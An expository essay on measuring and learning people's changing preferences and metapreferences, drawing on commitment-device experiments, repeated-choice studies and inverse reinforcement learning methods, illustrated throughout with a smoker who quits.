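Later research has refined these methods, but they still need outside help. *Supervised Reward Inference* also learns from data how behaviour relates to rewards. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats bias as a property of each response, so the system can keep good answers to questions that often mislead people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether people can be led to express their preferences in the way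 the algorithm assumes. A bias can also be useful if the analyst knows what it is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever reward she prefers, but an over-optimistic person risks it to reach the reward she values more, which reveals her preference.

For the smoker, the most useful suggestion may be Sammy Martin's proposal, made in a comment on Armstrong's 2020 post, to compare what people do with what they approve of. A person's preferences should influence both, so a mismatch between the two is probably due to bias. If the assistant had asked the woman at 30 and again at 40 what she thought of her craving, it could tell some of the four accounts apart. If only her bodily state had changed, she would have had no objection at either age. If she had always hoped to lose the taste, she would have disapproved at both. If her metapreference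 had changed, or she had corrected a mistake about the harm, she would have started to disapprove between those ages, and asking what she believed at each age could help to separate these two accounts. This all assumes that she answers sincerely and understands her own attitudes, which is again a normative assumption, though one that people make about each other every day.

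## Measuring metapreferences and how far they move

To compare what people do with what they approve of, an assistant needs a way to observe their approval. Researchers have measured it by offering people the chance to restrict their own later choices at a price, and by asking them what they approve of.

### Paying for fewer options

Suppose someone offers the smoker at 30 a $4 box that will lock her cigarettes away until tomorrow night. If she follows one consistent plan, as Becker and Murphy's rational addict does, the box is worthless to her, because she can leave the cigarettes alone without it if she would rather not smoke tomorrow. She has a reason to pay only if she expects to smoke tomorrow and would prefer, today, that she did not.

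Her payment is behavioural evidence of a metapreference, because she is spending money to stop one of her own desires from moving her to act. In Frankfurt's terms, it suggests a second-order volition. Economists call an arrangement like the box a commitment device, and they have tested several in the field.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers a savings account to help them quit. Smokers who accepted deposited money for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at 12 months. If the offer had no effect on people who declined it, it raised the pass rate of those who accepted by about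 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11).

Even so, 66% of the smokers who staked their own money on quitting failed to quit, according to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*. The researchers also offered some smokers cue cards to help with cravings. Over 99% accepted the cards, but a year later only about 5% said they still used them. Accepting a card is much weaker evidence of a wish to quit than staking money.

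Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, measured how much money people would give up to commit themselves to sobriety. He asked 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai to visit an office every day for three weeks and take a breathalyser test. He paid some of them extra for arriving sober, paid others a similar amount whether or not they had been drinking, and let the rest choose between the two arrangements. In three sets of weekly decisions, more than half chose the sobriety payments even when the flat payment was at least as good however much they drank. More than a third still chose them when the flat payment was higher than the most they could earn by arriving sober every day. These men gave up at least about 10% of a day's income, which simply expecting to be sober would not explain.

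The incentives raised the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, or about a third. But the men drank nearly as much as before, mostly because they moved their drinking to later in the day. Their choices show that many wanted to be sober during the day, but not that they wanted to lose their taste for alcohol.

In the third experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021, *Digital Addiction*) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their phones to record screen time. The app also let a randomly chosen group set daily limits on each of their other apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most users could not immediately override a limit they had reached. Nobody paid them to set limits, but in the last three weeks 78% had limits tight enough that they would have reduced their use before the experiment. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits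 cut the time people spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. About 58% would give up some money, and 20% would give up more than $10.

### What a payment leaves open

The smoker's payment for the box depends on how bad she thinks it would be to smoke tomorrow, and also on how likely she thinks she is to do it. If we ignore the inconvenience of the box, then

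most she will pay = chance that she would smoke × how much worse smoking seems to her today

Suppose one woman thinks she has an 80% chance of smoking and would pay $5 to avoid it if she were otherwise certain to smoke. Another thinks her chance is 40% but would pay $10 to avoid certain smoking. Both will pay $4 for the box, although the second woman disapproves twice as strongly. The formula also makes it hard to use payments to track a metapreference over time. If the first woman's expected chance of smoking falls to 20%, she will pay only $1, and once she has quit for good she will pay nothing, even if her opinion of smoking has never changed.

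People's forecasts can be wrong too. Participants in the phone experiment who had neither limits nor payments repeatedly underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. Most of the smokers who signed the deposit contract also presumably expected to get their money back. Someone who foresees no temptation will not pay for protection from it, however much she would disapprove of giving in, so refusing a commitment device is poor evidence that she has no metapreference. Someone who overestimates her weakness may pay for one she does not need.

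Social pressure can also produce demand for commitment. J-PAL notes that some of the smokers had frequent contact with the people who collected their deposits, which may explain part of the effect. A smoker might also sign because she is embarrassed to refuse. Allcott and colleagues cite research showing that people may take up commitment devices to please an experimenter or because they choose carelessly. They think these problems matter less in their own experiment, since people kept their limits for weeks and those who set tighter limits also tended to report a stronger wish to cut down. But their surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their stated ideal, and they suspect that offering limits without this encouragement would have had a smaller effect.

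Finally, paying for the box does not prove that she has any view about her desires. A woman with present bias may prefer, a day ahead, to protect her lungs, and buy the box for that reason alone. Frankfurt's wanton could do the same. If the buyer does have a view, she may want to resist the craving or to be rid of it, and the purchase doesn't show which.

### Asking about wanted and unwanted desires

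Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask people how they feel about their own desires. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, classify preferences by whether a person likes something and whether she likes that fact about herself. They call a film she enjoys but wishes she didn't a "guilty pleasure", and exercise, if she dislikes it and dislikes that about herself, a "guilty hatred". They also distinguish guilt from a wish to change. One of them dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them, whereas a person with a guilty pleasure may have no wish to lose it. A survey of smokers would therefore need at least three questions: whether they like smoking, whether they mind liking it, and whether they want to stop liking it.

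Allcott and colleagues asked participants whether they had used their phones too much, too little or the right amount over the past three weeks, and by what percentage they would ideally have changed their use. Of the participants, 42% said the right amount and 0.5% said too little. The rest said too much, and would ideally have cut their use by 34% on average. The average participant wanted to spend 22% less time on Facebook but did not want to change their use of email or maps. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, report that social media and smartphones are among the activities for which people most often perceive self-control problems.

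These answers measure a metapreference only indirectly, because they are about using a phone rather than wanting to use it. They are consistent with behaviour, since people who wanted larger cuts also tended to set tighter limits and to value having those limits more. But answering a question puts no money at stake, and a smoker may tell a researcher that she wishes she didn't want cigarettes because it sounds respectable. Payments and answers have different weaknesses, so they give better evidence together than separately, as when someone says she wants to quit and also stakes money on it.

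In *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences?*, Ferreira argues that welfare economics should use information of this kind. When someone's choices are inconsistent, economists often assume that she has one stable preference and that her departures from it are mistakes. Ferreira objects that people identify with some of their inconsistent choices and with some changes in their preferences. He calls the preferences a person identifies with "reflexive" and does not think economists should treat choices based on them as mistakes.

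Suppose a woman smokes on Fridays and refuses cigarettes on Mondays. An economist who ranks two options only when her choices never conflict cannot say whether smoking is better for her. If she tells him that she disowns her Friday choices, he can set them aside and conclude that she is better off not smoking. But if she regards Friday's cigarette as part of a good weekend, she has made no mistake, and her preference depends on the day.

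Ferreira sketches one model in which people judge their past choices and another in which they identify, or fail to identify, with the preferences behind their choices as those preferences change. The two models could give different results for a smoker who welcomed the prospect of smoking for life at 30 but regrets every cigarette at 40.

### The same moral choice up to ten times

The obvious way to look for change is to ask the same people the same question several times. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with moral choices. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients who needed a transplant and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including number of dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, past violent crimes, and drinks per day before diagnosis.

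Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and 404 of these completed at least three sessions. The results are for these 404, of whom 132 completed all five sessions. The sessions were up to three days apart, and the study lasted up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that people would not recognise the repeats.

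Someone who completed five sessions saw each repeated pair ten times. If she chose the same patient eight of those times, her response instability for that pair was 20%. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% across the six pairs. People who made all ten choices by tossing a coin would average about 38%.

Instability was higher for pairs that a person found difficult, and for people who considered more features or took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. But fixed preferences could also produce this pattern, because under the noisily rational formula people reverse close choices more often even when their preferences stay the same. With β = 1, someone who prefers patient A by a gap of 2.75 will choose B about 6% of the time. If the gap is 1.4, she will choose B about 20% of the time.

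The second measure comes closer to detecting change. For each person, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to the answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and corrected for chance agreement. If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the stability score is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.7. Noise can make two sessions look different, but a constant level of noise would not make sessions further apart differ more. Sessions further apart did differ more, though the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12 between stability and the time between sessions).

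Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median on each measure:

| | Similar model each session | Changing model |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers to repeated pairs | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unsteady answers to repeated pairs | 55 people | 153 people |

People with steady answers tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Those with unsteady answers but similar models kept using many features. The 153 people who were unsteady on both measures also used many features, but changed the weight they gave to each. The researchers report that this group's models had moved further with each session, but they measured movement by adding up the changes so far, and that total can never fall.

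The 153 people who were unsteady on both measures were harder to predict than the 147 who were steady on both. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. Its gap was 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Some gap was inevitable, because no fixed model can correctly predict both of a person's answers when they contradict each other. Models trained on one session also tended to do worse the later the session they were tested on, which is more informative. For the unsteady group, this trend was clear for three of the four sessions used for training. Real change would explain it, but so would people paying less attention towards the end.

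Keswani and colleagues stress that choices alone cannot show why someone comes to rely on a single feature. She may have worked out what she cares about, or she may be tired. An AI system should follow her later answers if she has learned something and her earlier ones if she is tired. The researchers therefore want developers to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. In their own study, they asked participants who finished all five sessions to describe how they had decided, but only once, at the end.

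A view about who should get a kidney is a first-order preference, even though it is a moral one. The study therefore shows that considered moral judgements can waver within two weeks, but it did not measure whether people approved of the considerations that swayed them.

### Risk attitudes a year apart

In *Searching for preference stability in a state dependent world*, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) tested, over a longer interval, Stigler and Becker's idea that choices change only when circumstances do. They studied 121 women from poor neighbourhoods of Delhi who had applied for a six-month tailoring course, 82 of whom won a place in a public lottery. All 121 played the same games in 2010, before the lottery, and again in 2011, five months after the course ended. In one game, each woman received 50 rupees and could stake any part of it on an even chance of getting back four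 times her stake. In another, she filled small bags with beans and chose between a fixed amount per bag and a rate four times as high that was paid only if she filled at least as many bags as a rival.

The course raised monthly income by 150% relative to the women who did not get a place, but average attitudes to risk and competition hardly changed in either group. Average overconfidence about filling bags fell in both groups, which the 2014 discussion paper on the experiment attributes to practice. The women differed greatly from one another in both years, which counts against the other half of Stigler and Becker's thesis, that tastes are much the same in everyone.

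The average can stay almost the same while individual women's choices change. Among those who missed out on the course, the average change in measured risk aversion was only 0.09, but the standard deviation of the changes was 0.96. That is larger than the standard deviation of risk aversion between the women in 2010, which was 0.54. The figures in the discussion paper imply a correlation of only about 0.13 between a woman's risk aversion in 2010 and in 2011. One choice a year is a noisy measure and there were only 39 women in this group, so we can't conclude that their attitudes really changed. But a system could have predicted very little about a woman's choice in 2011 from her choice in 2010.

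Only the women who missed out on the course provide a real test of the theory. For the women who took it, the researchers would have counted unchanged choices as stability and attributed any change to their new circumstances. The trained women's risk choices varied more from one year to the next than they did between women, and the discussion paper treats this as consistent with stable preferences.

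The discussion paper also describes a study that followed Danish adults for 17 months. Their attitudes to risk varied somewhat but did not generally rise or fall. The study kept only 38% of its original participants, compared with 83% in Delhi. If people whose lives have been disrupted are harder to find again, a study that loses many participants will tend to overstate stability.

### A second judgement after the event

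Researchers can also follow up with people who have seen how a decision turned out. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that collects a user's rating of a chatbot's answer straight after the conversation. If the user later opens an email on the same topic with enough of the same words, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about hotels, BITE shows her the answer again and prompts her to say whether she would now rate it differently.

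Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 answers twice, on average 44 hours apart. The second time, they lowered their trust in 32 answers and raised it in 8. They lowered their relevance ratings for 36 answers and raised them for 18. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five kinds of rating, and only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). Five independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 by chance about 23% of the time. The study also had no comparison group that rated answers again without a related email, and asking people whether they would rate an answer differently may encourage them to do so.

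The interviews suggest that many of the revisions had little to do with preferences. One participant relied on ChatGPT when she confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. She wanted accurate answers throughout, and had discovered that this one was wrong. This is like the smoker learning that "light" cigarettes are harmful.

Another participant's change looks more like a shift in metapreference. The study's repeated questions made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her, and she decided to give its praise less weight. She may have enjoyed the praise as much as before but become less willing to let it influence her. If so, the questions meant to measure her attitudes helped change them.

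### Are metapreferences more stable than preferences?

Ashton and Franklin write that metapreferences can change but are more stable than preferences. In their example, passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat but not her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish. They cite a book by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew for the general claim but offer no data. The discussion paper on the Delhi experiment takes nearly the opposite view, which it draws from Hirschman. It treats preferences as tastes that people don't argue about, and metapreferences as values, which can change because people do argue about them.

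The fast-food example compares a passing appetite with a general attitude. A general first-order preference, such as liking burgers, would also stay the same during a walk past a restaurant. Some second-order desires are fleeting, as when a man watches a documentary about marathons and, for one evening, wishes he loved running. A fair comparison would use equally general first-order and second-order preferences, with the same people asked about both at the same intervals.

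A study comparing the stability of preferences and metapreferences would also have to allow for noise, because people may find questions about their own desires harder to answer. Suppose answers to "do you enjoy smoking?" correlate at 0.8 when researchers repeat the question on the same day, and at 0.6 a year later. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 corrects for the noise and gives a correlation of 0.75 for the preference. If answers to "do you wish you didn't enjoy it?" correlate at only 0.5 on the same day and 0.45 a year later, they are less consistent, but the corrected correlation is 0.45 divided by 0.5, or 0.9, so the metapreference is more stable than the preference.

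Allcott and colleagues provide a partial test, because they asked people three times how far their phone use was from their ideal. Some participants learned in the second survey that they would later receive a bonus of $50 for each hour by which they reduced their average daily use of the six apps, up to $150. By the next survey, three weeks later, the bonus had not yet started and these people were using the apps only about 5 minutes a day less than the control group, but they wanted a larger reduction in their phone use than the control group did. The promise of a payment had therefore changed what they said about their ideal use. The researchers suggest that these participants had hoped to cut down early and were disappointed in themselves.

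The bonus cut use of the six apps by 56 minutes a day, and the average further reduction people wanted fell by about 9 percentage points. If their ideals had stayed the same, it should have fallen by about 16 points. Before the experiment, people used their phones for 333 minutes a day and wanted to cut this by roughly 20% on average, which implies an ideal of about 266 minutes. After a 56-minute cut, they would have needed to cut only another 4% to reach it. Perhaps their ideal fell as they got used to spending less time on their phones. But this is a rough calculation from group averages, and people may not work out their ideal use so precisely.

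Metapreferences look more stable when measured by the limits people set. About 89% of the people who could set limits had a binding one at some point, and 78% had one in the final three weeks, so roughly seven in eight of those who ever had a binding limit still had one at the end. But keeping a limit takes no effort, since it stays in place until someone changes it. The experiment also lasted only 12 weeks, whereas the smoker example spans ten years, from age 30 to 40.

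These results do not support treating metapreferences as the stable level. People's stated ideal phone use changed within three weeks, and the experiment does not show whether a comparable first-order preference would have changed more or less. An assistant could begin to find out for the smoker by asking her every few months whether she enjoys smoking and whether she wishes she didn't. It could also repeat some of the questions within a day or two to see how much her answers vary by chance.

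## Algorithms that learn from people who change

Even with years of such answers, an assistant would need a way to combine them with the woman's behaviour. Most algorithms that learn from people who change use behaviour alone. Each lets something about the person vary and holds the rest fixed, and what it holds fixed largely determines how it would explain why she stopped smoking.

### Biases and false beliefs

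Evans and colleagues assume that a person's utilities don't change over time. They infer these utilities together with her beliefs, how steeply she discounts the future, how random her choices are, and whether she foresees her own temptations. A "naive" person expects to stick to her plans, while a "sophisticated" one correctly predicts when she will give in. In their example, Alice, who is naive, sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

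Suppose that Alice reaches the doughnut shop after three steps and would reach the cafe after five. A doughnut is worth 10 to her and the cafe is worth c, and she divides each value by one plus the number of steps left. At the start the doughnut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the cafe c/6, so she heads for the cafe only if c is above 15. At the shop the doughnut is worth 10 and the cafe c/3, so she gives in only if c is below 30. If she sets out for the cafe but stops for a doughnut, she must value the cafe at between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the doughnut. An analyst who ignored temptation would conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

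In a harder test, Evans and colleagues used three walks by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the long route. A model without present bias infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the third walk as noise. Their model, which allows for present bias, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, and 27 of 50 human judges (54%) agreed. If the judges had guessed at random, at least 27 would have agreed about a third of the time. Another of their experiments provides better evidence. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area, and showed them two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. These people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

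If, at 30, the smoker sometimes walked home the long way to avoid the tobacconist, a system of this kind could infer that she would rather not smoke, even though she smoked on most days. But it treats her undiscounted utilities as what she really wants, which is a normative assumption. It also assumes that those utilities never change, so it could attribute her quitting to new beliefs, fewer temptations or chance, but not to a change in what she values.

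### People who are still learning

Sometimes a person's behaviour changes because she is finding out what she likes or how to get it. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows that an observer can learn more from such a person than from an expert.

Their simplest example has two actions, which we can picture as buttons on a machine. Button A usually gives an apple and button B a banana, but with probability ε the machine gives the other fruit. Suppose that a person's favourite fruit is worth 1 to her and the other −1, and that β = 2. When ε = 0.1, an expert who likes apples and knows how the machine works expects 0.8 from A and −0.8 from B, and presses A 96% of the time. When ε = 0.4, the difference is much smaller and she presses A only 69% of the time. When ε = 0.5, the buttons do the same thing, so we can't infer her favourite fruit from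 her choices.

A beginner has no expectations and presses A by chance. She gets an apple and takes this one result as the value of A. If she prefers apples, she now values A at 1 and B at 0, and presses A again with probability 88%. If she prefers bananas, she values A at −1 and presses it again with probability 12%. These probabilities don't depend on ε, so when the machine is unreliable, her second press is more informative than an expert's, as long as the observer saw which fruit came out.

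Watching someone learn can also resolve an ambiguity that watching an expert cannot. Giles and Chan built a small environment in which an expert would behave identically under any of four possible reward functions. After watching a simulated learner with β = 5 for 500 rounds, their algorithm identified the correct one with near certainty.

This works only if the analyst knows that the person is learning. In a grid with 25 equally likely reward functions, an algorithm that treated a learner as an expert had raised the probability of the true one barely above the initial 4% after 181 rounds. Errors about how the person learned mattered less. When a learning parameter that runs from 0 to 1 was set to 0.5, the algorithm gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8. But all the learners were simulated, and a real person may not learn by any of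 the rules that Giles and Chan tried.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can be sure of without knowing the exact learning rule. They begin with "no-regret" learners, whose average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. A simple prediction is that such a learner likes best whatever she chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who follows these predictions loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does.

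An observer can't be sure of learning anything from a person's choices beyond her favourite option. Someone who orders tea every day may love tea and dislike everything else, or she may like all drinks equally. Ordering tea gives her no regret in either case, so however long the observer watches, any estimate of how much she likes coffee will be badly wrong in at least one of the two.

The results are better for someone whose choices settle into the noisily rational pattern. If she ends up ordering tea 70% of the time, coffee 20% and juice 10%, then with β = 1 she values tea at ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 more than coffee and 1.95 more than juice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of an observer who simply counts her choices shrinks towards zero, provided that her own estimates improve fast enough and no option becomes too rare. Her occasional odd choices help the observer because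 they show how much less she values the alternatives. Similar guarantees for two other measures of error are still conjectures.

All these results assume that the true reward function stays fixed while the person learns about it. If it changed, counting would only average her old and new tastes. A model of this kind would suggest that the smoker smoked until she discovered that she didn't like it. That is believable for a girl who tries a cigarette at 17 and gives up within a month, but much less so for a woman who has smoked every day for ten years.

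### Rewards that drift or switch

Other methods let the reward function itself change, and researchers have tested several of them on mice. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe what a mouse wants with a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every place in a maze. The reward for being at place s at time t is

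r(s, t) = w₁(t) × map₁(s) + w₂(t) × map₂(s) + ...

The maps stay the same, while each weight w takes a small random step every second. The algorithm infers both the maps and the weights. Ashwood and colleagues chose the typical step size by testing how well different values predicted runs they had held back.

When applied to thirsty mice in a labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points, the method found one map that rewarded the water spout and another that rewarded the entrance, which the mice used as home. The weight on the water map started high when a mouse entered, then declined, and after about six seconds home was more rewarding. For mice that were not thirsty, the method found an "explore" map instead of a water map. For both groups, the method predicted new runs far better than methods with a fixed reward.

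Ashwood and colleagues say they need more than a hundred runs. They used about 200 for each group, selecting similar runs so that all would follow a similar course over time. But the smoker lives through the years from 30 to 40 only once. A system could pool her record with those of other smokers, but it would have to assume that they all changed on a similar schedule. The selection also left out roughly the first 25 runs of each thirsty mouse, which Ashwood and colleagues welcomed because they were not studying learning. Their method assumes that a mouse already knows the maze, so learning would look like a change in what the mouse wants.

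*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models sudden switches between a few reward functions instead of gradual drift. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend this idea in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. In their model, a mouse is in one of several hidden modes, each with its own reward function. The chance of switching depends on the current mode and the mouse's location. The rule that sets this chance is learned from the data but doesn't change over time. On longer records from the same thirsty mice, a model with three modes fitted best, one each for water, home and exploring.

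Ke and colleagues also let the reward depend on where the mouse has just been. In the explore mode, a mouse already at the spout got a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which makes sense because the spout gave water at most once every 90 seconds. When they left out this dependence, their model divided the same run into many rapid switches. The number of shifts an analyst finds therefore depends on how much of the past she includes in the reward function. Becker similarly put past consumption into the utility function and kept the function itself fixed.

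*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when rewards can vary, the usual ambiguity about them can arise again at every time step. It addresses this by assuming that the rewards switch only a few times, or that the rewards at different times are built from the same features. Limiting the number of metapreference shifts in the employer's hiring record served the same purpose.

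### Tracking change and averaging out noise

A system that follows a changing preference has to decide how much old evidence to keep. Suppose that an assistant gets one reading a month of how much the woman likes smoking. Each reading has random error with a standard deviation of 2, while her true liking falls by δ a month. If the assistant averages the last n readings, the random errors partly cancel, but the average describes her as she was (n − 1)/2 months ago. The expected squared error is

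4/n + (δ × (n − 1)/2)²

| Readings averaged | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 3.64 |
| 40 | 3.90 | 60.94 |

The best choice is about 10 months of readings if she changes slowly and 4 if she changes quickly. The assistant therefore needs to know roughly how fast she changes before it can measure what she wants now. It can estimate the speed from her record, as Ashwood and colleagues did for mice, but only by assuming that the speed is fairly constant.

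*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to chatbots. It modifies direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on people's comparisons of answers without fitting a separate reward model. The modified method multiplies each comparison's weight by a factor γ for every time step since it was made, so older comparisons count less. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from 50 steps earlier counts about 8% as much as one made now.

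They prove a limit on how far the resulting chatbot can fall short. The proof has separate terms for learning from noisy data and for tracking change, and it assumes a known upper limit, B, on the total drift. They set γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where d is the number of parameters and T is the number of time steps. With 8 parameters and 100 steps, γ is 0.9 if B is 8, and 0.8 if B is 32.

Son and colleagues simulated the drift in their experiments. In some, they labelled older comparisons with one automatic grader and newer ones with another. When the switch came late and affected most of the labels, their method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training, and it did no worse when nothing changed. In others, they gradually replaced American survey answers with German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Their method then predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared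 with about 55% for ordinary methods. The algorithm can therefore follow a change, but a shift from one country's opinions to another's is weak evidence of how one person changes.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gets a similar effect by updating its estimate in steps of constant size. If the steps shrank over time, the estimate would settle and stop responding to changes. Constant steps let it follow a reward function that jumps at unknown times, but the estimate never becomes fully precise.

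None of these methods takes into account whether the person approves of the change. Son and colleagues' algorithm would adapt to the smoker just as quickly whether she lost the taste through her own effort or regained it because of an advertisement.

### Learning from corrections

An assistant that can talk to its user can learn her preferences without waiting for a pattern in her choices. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built an assistant that keeps written notes on each user. If a request is unclear and the notes don't help, it asks a question before acting. If it gets something wrong, the user corrects it afterwards and it revises its notes.

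The theory assumes that a user's preferences change at most K times over T requests and stay fixed in between. If requests are clear, an assistant that never learns from corrections may keep getting a constant share of them wrong, because it has no way to detect that a preference has changed. One that updates after its first error makes at most about one mistake per change, or about three mistakes if preferences change three times in 1,000 requests. The assistant doesn't need to know K, but the guarantee is weak if K is large.

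Liang and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose preferences they changed halfway through. The table gives the percentage of new tasks that each version got right, without further help from the user:

| Version of the assistant | Household tasks, before | Household tasks, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
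| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

On household tasks, the version that only asked questions did worse after the change than the version with no memory. Its notes expressed little uncertainty, so it rarely asked the questions that would have shown they were out of date. On shopping tasks, it still did much better than the version with no memory, but worse than the versions that learned from corrections.

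The proof assumes that every correction reveals the right action, so one correction is enough. This is like relying on a single reading in the earlier calculation, which works well only if there is little noise. The proof also treats the user's most recent statement as her preference. Suppose the smoker at 30 tells her assistant in the morning not to buy cigarettes, then complains at midnight that there are none. The assistant would record the complaint as a change of preference, although the next morning she might say that she had wanted it to ignore exactly that craving.

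### Dynamic Preference Inference

*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynamic Preference Inference, a method that an artificial agent with several objectives uses to infer its own priorities from its recent experience. The method doesn't observe anyone's choices, although its name suggests a way to learn what people want.

In one simulated task, the agent waits in a queue for food and can cut in. Waiting uses energy, while cutting in loses it points for morality. A neural network takes the last few states and outputs a range of plausible weights for the two objectives. The agent draws several sets of weights from this range and acts on the set that gives its predicted returns the highest weighted total. If it predicts a return of 6 for energy and 2 for morality, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give 3.2, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 5.2, so it acts on the second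 set, which favours energy.

This works well in the simulations. In a maze with changing deadlines, hazards and energy costs, the agent reached the goal in 59% of attempts, compared with about 1% for an agent with fixed weights. In the queue it succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 25% for the best of the other methods in the main test. Cao and colleagues note that all their environments are controlled simulations.

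The method would be a risky way to infer a person's values because it favours weights on objectives that are going well. Cao and colleagues also add a training term that discourages the agent from caring about what it can't currently achieve. A woman who kept failing to quit smoking would get poor returns on health and good ones on pleasure. If we modelled her this way, we would infer that health had stopped mattering to her, when she might care about it more after each failure.

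### What each method would make of the smoker

The methods that learn from someone else's behaviour or feedback would explain the woman's quitting in different ways, depending on what they hold fixed:

| Method | What can change | What stays fixed | Why she quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Beliefs and surroundings | Utilities and biases | She learned something or met fewer temptations |
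| Giles and Chan; Abdel Sadek and colleagues | What she expects from each option | The true reward function | She found out that she didn't like smoking |
| Ashwood and colleagues | Weights on her goals | The goals and the typical size of a change | Health gradually came to matter more |
| Ke and colleagues | Her current mode | The modes and the rule for switching | She entered a mode in which she doesn't smoke |
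| Son and colleagues | Her reward function | The limit on total drift | Her reward function drifted |
| Liang and colleagues | Her preferences, a few times | The reliability of her corrections | Her preference switched |

In each case, the fixed part helps the system predict changes and decide how to respond to them, as a stable metapreference might otherwise do. If the woman had wanted to be rid of her craving since she was 30, a system that knew this could expect her to smoke less over time and could treat a relapse as a setback. A drift rate or a switching rule also helps a system predict her behaviour, but it isn't a view she holds about her own desires, so it gives the system no reason to encourage or resist a change.

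### A learner with a shifting metapreference

To handle a shifting metapreference, a system would have to track two hidden variables, such as a smoker's first-order preferences R(t) and her metapreference M(t). It would need evidence about M(t) besides her ordinary choices, because almost any series of changes in what she wants is compatible with some series of metapreferences. That evidence could come from her answers to questions about her craving, or from her paying to have her cigarettes locked away.

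The system would also need a model of how her metapreference affects her behaviour. If she comes to dislike her craving, she might resist it, avoid the tobacconist, or do nothing for years. Without such a model, the assistant could use her answers to decide what to do for her, but not to interpret her smoking.

Finally, it would need an assumption about how often metapreferences shift. Suppose that the assistant asks her once a year whether she wishes the craving gone, and that her answer reflects her real view 80% of the time. For many years she says no, and then she starts to say yes. The probability that her metapreference has really shifted depends on how likely the assistant thinks a shift is in any one year:

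| Times in a row she has said yes | If the yearly chance of a shift is 5% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 57% | 20% |
| 3 | 84% | 51% |

An assistant that assumed a shift rate of 5% would think a shift more likely than not after her second yes, while one that assumed 1% would think so only after her third. The assistant can't tell from her record alone which rate is right, since she may change her mind about the craving only once in her life. It could use figures from other people, but then it would have to assume that she changes as often as they do. A learner that allows metapreferences to shift would therefore still have a fixed top-level assumption, in this case the rate at which they shift.

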